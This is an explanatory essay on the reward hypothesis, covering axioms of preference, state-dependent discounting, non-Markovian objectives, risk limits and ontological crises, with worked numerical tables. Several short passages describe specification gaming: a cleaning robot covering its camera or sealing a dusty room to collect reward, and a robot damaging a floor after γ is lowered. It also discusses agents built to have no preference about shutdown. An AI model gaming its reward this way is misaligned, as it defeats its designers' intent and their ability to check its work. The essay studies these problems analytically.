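Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the proportion without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so these proportions don't show how often a designer would run into this problem.

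### The cliff example

Pitis starts from the agent's preferences rather than a list of policies. He uses the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A.
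- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Pitis adds three axioms about time. The agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour, it ranks its plans for later in the same way before and after its current action, and changes to its policy matter less and less as they move into the distant future. Together, the axioms imply that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π is

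U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

The proof compares utility just before the action with expected utility just after it. Both rank all later plans in the same way, so the two scales can differ only by a constant and a positive factor, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The constant is the reward and the factor is the discount. The axioms don't require the factor to be the same for every state and action.

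In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up.

| What the agent does | Intended utility | Utility with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Jumps from the middle path at once | 80 | 80 |
| Takes one step on the middle path, then jumps | 70 | 70 |
| Jumps from the high path at once, then again | 70 | 70 |
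| Takes one step on the high path, then jumps twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stays on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stays on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

One step on the middle path lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so at γ = 0.9 its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. One step on the high path lowers it from 70 to 60, which requires a reward of −3. Repeated forever, these rewards have discounted sums of −20 and −30, so the agent ranks the middle path above the high one. Any other fixed γ gives the same wrong order, with a gap of 10. If the discount factor can differ between the paths, a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 on the middle path, give the intended utilities of 50 and 0.

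An optimal agent would not be affected. Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function gives the right optimal policy and the right value for it. The column for γ = 0.9 comes from such a reward function, and its optimal policy is correctly to get to the low path as soon as possible. But suppose the agent hasn't discovered that it can jump a second time. It then chooses between staying on the high path, worth 50, and jumping once and staying on the middle path, worth −2. Under the fixed-γ rewards, these values become −30 and −20, so the agent makes the worse choice and jumps.

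Pitis even allows discount factors above 1. Suppose that when the agent tries to stay on the high path, it trips half the time and falls to the middle one, from which it then jumps. With a factor of 1.2, trying to stay has a finite utility of 182.5, because the agent is certain to trip eventually.

### Goals stated before the environment

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because this leaves the agent little to work out. They instead define goals as preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. This definition does not refer to the environment, which only determines which histories the agent can bring about.

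If a goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and one can define the reward for each step as the increase in u. In this sense the reward hypothesis is true of any such goal. But the reward may depend on the entire history so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let tA be the history A with t added at the beginning. In terms of utility, the axiom is

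u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, this becomes u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). The utility of the step is its reward, and γ(t) discounts everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over histories can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. In the task with X and Y, taking a in Y is better after a in X and worse after b in X. Bowling and colleagues point out that such tasks violate the new axiom, while tasks about unreachable states violate their assumption that policies with the same outcomes are equally good.

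### Testing the axiom on work and play

Temporal γ-indifference is less familiar than the other axioms, so it helps to test it on a preference a person might have. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that either works or plays each day. Work has a value of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Play has a value of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A plan's total value is the sum of its discounted values for work and play.

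For a single day, play is better than work by 0.2. But after a day of play, working on the second day gives a total of 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77, and playing again gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so work is now better by 0.02. γ(t) would therefore have to be −0.02/0.2 = −0.1, which violates the axiom.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work for ever | 3.20 |
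| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

An agent that recalculates each morning always plans to start work tomorrow, so it plays forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time, it is unclear what makes one policy better than another.

The axiom rightly excludes this agent, but it also excludes a more sensible one that has the same preferences on the first day and sticks to its plan. That agent only needs to remember how much weight play still has. If the state includes this weight, the designer can use a fixed γ of 0.9 and set the reward to 0.3 for work and 0.5 × (5/9)ᵏ for play on day k, counting from 0. Play is then worth 0.28 on the second day, so the agent goes to work. Pitis proposes a general method of this kind, which adds one parameter for each objective.

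However, consistency also means that by day 10 the reward for play is only 0.0014 and the agent never plays again, although a person on day 10 would probably care about play as much as ever. Pitis therefore also considers a rule that gives up some consistency to treat different times more fairly.

He proves that the conflict is general. Suppose several objectives each satisfy the axioms, and the combined preference should also satisfy them and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. Each objective's future value is multiplied by its own discount factor, but the sum's future value must be multiplied by a single one, so all the factors must be equal. A household robot that serves two people who differ in patience would face this problem.

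### Objections to completeness and independence

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) includes the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that it argues researchers accept too readily. It doesn't reject the hypothesis, but points out that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. The completeness axiom rules out values that cannot be compared, such as happiness and justice, and the independence axiom rules out some common attitudes to risk.

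*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) claims that both axioms fail for living things. Against completeness, it argues that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that nobody can rank these organisms against each other. This objection is weak because the axiom concerns one agent's preferences between outcomes. A grasshopper could have complete preferences even if there is no way to rank grasshoppers against grass.

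Their argument against independence is stronger. Many biological needs work as limits rather than as quantities to maximise, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible, with at most a 10% chance of injury:

| Option | Expected food | Chance of injury | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe field | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Risky field | 3 | 100% | No |
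| 10% safe field, 90% stay at home | 0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| 10% risky field, 90% stay at home | 0.3 | 10% | Yes |

The animal prefers the safe field to the risky one, but the preference reverses when each is mixed with staying at home. Its best plan is to choose the risky field 10% of the time and the safe field otherwise, which yields 1.2 units of food on average. No ordinary reward makes such a mixture strictly best, because some deterministic policy always maximises expected reward.

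Bowling and colleagues accept that limits of this kind can violate independence and continuity. Their theorem shows which goals a Markov reward can represent, but it doesn't show that every reasonable goal is among them. They answer the related objection that people often make irrational choices by arguing that a person's goals may satisfy the axioms even if the person's choices do not.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) changes the axioms to require independence only for chance in the environment, so an agent can strictly prefer to randomise its own actions. This allows for agents with an entropy bonus, but not for the animal with an injury limit, because its preference reverses even when the 10% chance comes from the weather rather than its own choice.

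*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom. With a fixed γ, the remaining axioms are equivalent to a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower reward matters only if all the higher ones tie. An agent that puts safety first and food second would accept no extra risk of injury for any amount of food. With a single reward and a penalty of C for injury, the agent would risk injury for one unit of food whenever the probability was below 1/C. A large enough C gives the right optimal policies in a known finite environment, but no finite C is sure to be large enough if the probabilities are unknown.

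Elliott Thornley and colleagues deliberately give up completeness. They propose agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but would have no preference between being shut down early and running for longer. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the shorter trajectory if someone added a small reward to it, whereas this agent would still have no preference. Assigning one number to each trajectory can't represent this lack of preference, because any two numbers can be compared.

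A reward function can express some attitudes to risk if the state includes more information. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose the goal is a high average total, with a penalty for variance. With equal chances, always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. Choosing the opposite is better if the penalty is more than twice the variance. A Markov reward can express this preference only if the state records the first amount, so that the designer can reward the opposite choice directly. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions keeping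 a total within a given range as one use of this approach.

### Whether γ belongs to the goal

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preferences determine both the reward and the discount factor γ(t), so choosing γ is part of stating the goal. A factor of 1 at every step corresponds to total or average reward, and a factor of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

Abel and Ho reach a similar view by comparing goals to language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they produce. Potential shaping changes the rewards but not the optimal behaviour, much as a sentence can be reworded without changing its meaning. Changing γ can alter the preferences that the same rewards produce, and so alter what those rewards mean.

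They also list objectives that they consider more expressive than an ordinary Markov reward, including Blackwell optimality. For Blackwell optimality, this seems doubtful in a single finite environment if the designer can choose γ, because at every γ close enough to 1 the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Blackwell optimality has an advantage when one reward function has to serve in many environments and no single γ is close enough to 1 for all of them.

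Engineers often adjust γ to make learning faster or more stable. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for each parcel it delivers. A careful route takes 15 steps. A shortcut takes 5 steps but damages the floor, and the robot receives a reward of −8 at step 65 for the repair.

| Route | Total without discounting | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 8.60 | 4.63 |
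| Shortcut | 2 | 5.35 | 7.45 |

If the designer intended γ = 0.99 and an engineer lowers it to 0.95 because training is unstable, the robot learns to damage the floor. The reward function hasn't changed, and the training results look good because they are calculated with the new γ. To catch the problem, the engineer would have to evaluate the trained policy at 0.99. If the designer had applied the penalty of 8 at step 3, when the damage happens, the careful route would be better at both discount factors.

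A lower γ can still be useful for learning or planning, as long as one evaluates the resulting policy with the γ that defines the goal. If a single γ is used for both purposes, lowering it to help learning or planning also changes the goal.

### One reward for several environments

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a matching reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them, even if the environments share states and actions.

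For example, suppose Alice thinks taking b is a mistake in both X and Y, and the two mistakes are equally bad. She ranks aa first, ab and ba equal, and bb last. Let x and y be the extra rewards for taking a rather than b in X and Y. The two mistakes reduce the total discounted reward equally if x times the discounted visits to X equals y times the discounted visits to Y. At γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in X and alternates makes 5.26 discounted visits to X and 4.74 to Y, so x must be 0.9y. In an environment where the agent moves from X to Y and stays there, it makes 1 discounted visit to X and 9 to Y, so x must be 9y. No positive x and y satisfy both conditions.

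Given a finite list of possible environments, an efficient algorithm can check whether one reward works in all of them. Defining the goal by preferences over histories avoids the problem, because each mistake then has a fixed penalty whenever it happens. But this limits the goal to what someone observes. Bowling and colleagues let the designer observe more than the agent and send it rewards based on those observations, which helps only if the designer can see what matters.

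### Rewards over unknown states

A designer may care about something that neither the agent nor anyone else observes directly. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dust can earn the reward by covering its camera. The designer wants to reward the absence of dust, but dust may not appear in the robot's observations, and a robot that learns its own model of the world may not have a state called "dusty".

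Vanessa Kosoy has studied rewards that an agent cannot perceive but can estimate by experiment, possibly losing some reward in the process. In her approach, two situations count as the same state if every course of action leads to the same probabilities of later observations in both. When a robot's camera is covered, a clean room and a dusty room are still different states, because the robot could uncover the camera and look. Their rewards can therefore differ.

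Under this definition, a reward function also cannot express goals about things that will never affect any observation. For example, if the robot seals a room so that nobody can ever check it, a clean sealed room and a dusty one are the same state and must have the same reward. The robot could then seal a dusty room instead of cleaning it, unless the reward function discourages sealing.

A different problem arises when the agent replaces its model, because a goal defined on the old model's states may have no meaning in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. He considered matching the states of the two models by how they behave, so that each new state takes its utility from the old states it most resembles. For example, if the new model splits an old state into two that behave the same way, both can take the old state's utility.

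The dynamics alone may not determine which states in the new model correspond to which states in the old one. In the right room, swapping R₁ and R₂ leaves the dynamics unchanged. If the old reward was 1 at R₂ and 0 at R₁, and the new model uses different names for the states, both ways of matching them fit equally well, but one gives the agent the opposite goal. To choose between them, the agent would also need to know what each state looks like. Even then, the designer might not agree with the result of a good match, since the designer may care about a distinction that is missing from the old model.

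A universal agent such as AIXI has no fixed list of states, since its hypotheses are programs that may have little in common. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter extended AIXI to utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations, which don't require a list of states. But some programs stop producing observations after a finite time, so the agent's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what happens next.

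On the first interpretation, missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. If 10% is missing at every step, the agent values later rewards as if γ were 0.9, although the designer never chose a discount factor. On the second interpretation, a cautious agent might assume the worst about the missing 10%. If rewards are never negative, the two agents value actions the same way, because the worst that can happen is that the agent gets nothing more, as in death. If rewards are never positive, death would end the agent's losses while the worst continuation would prolong them, so the two agents could choose opposite actions even with the same utility function and evidence.
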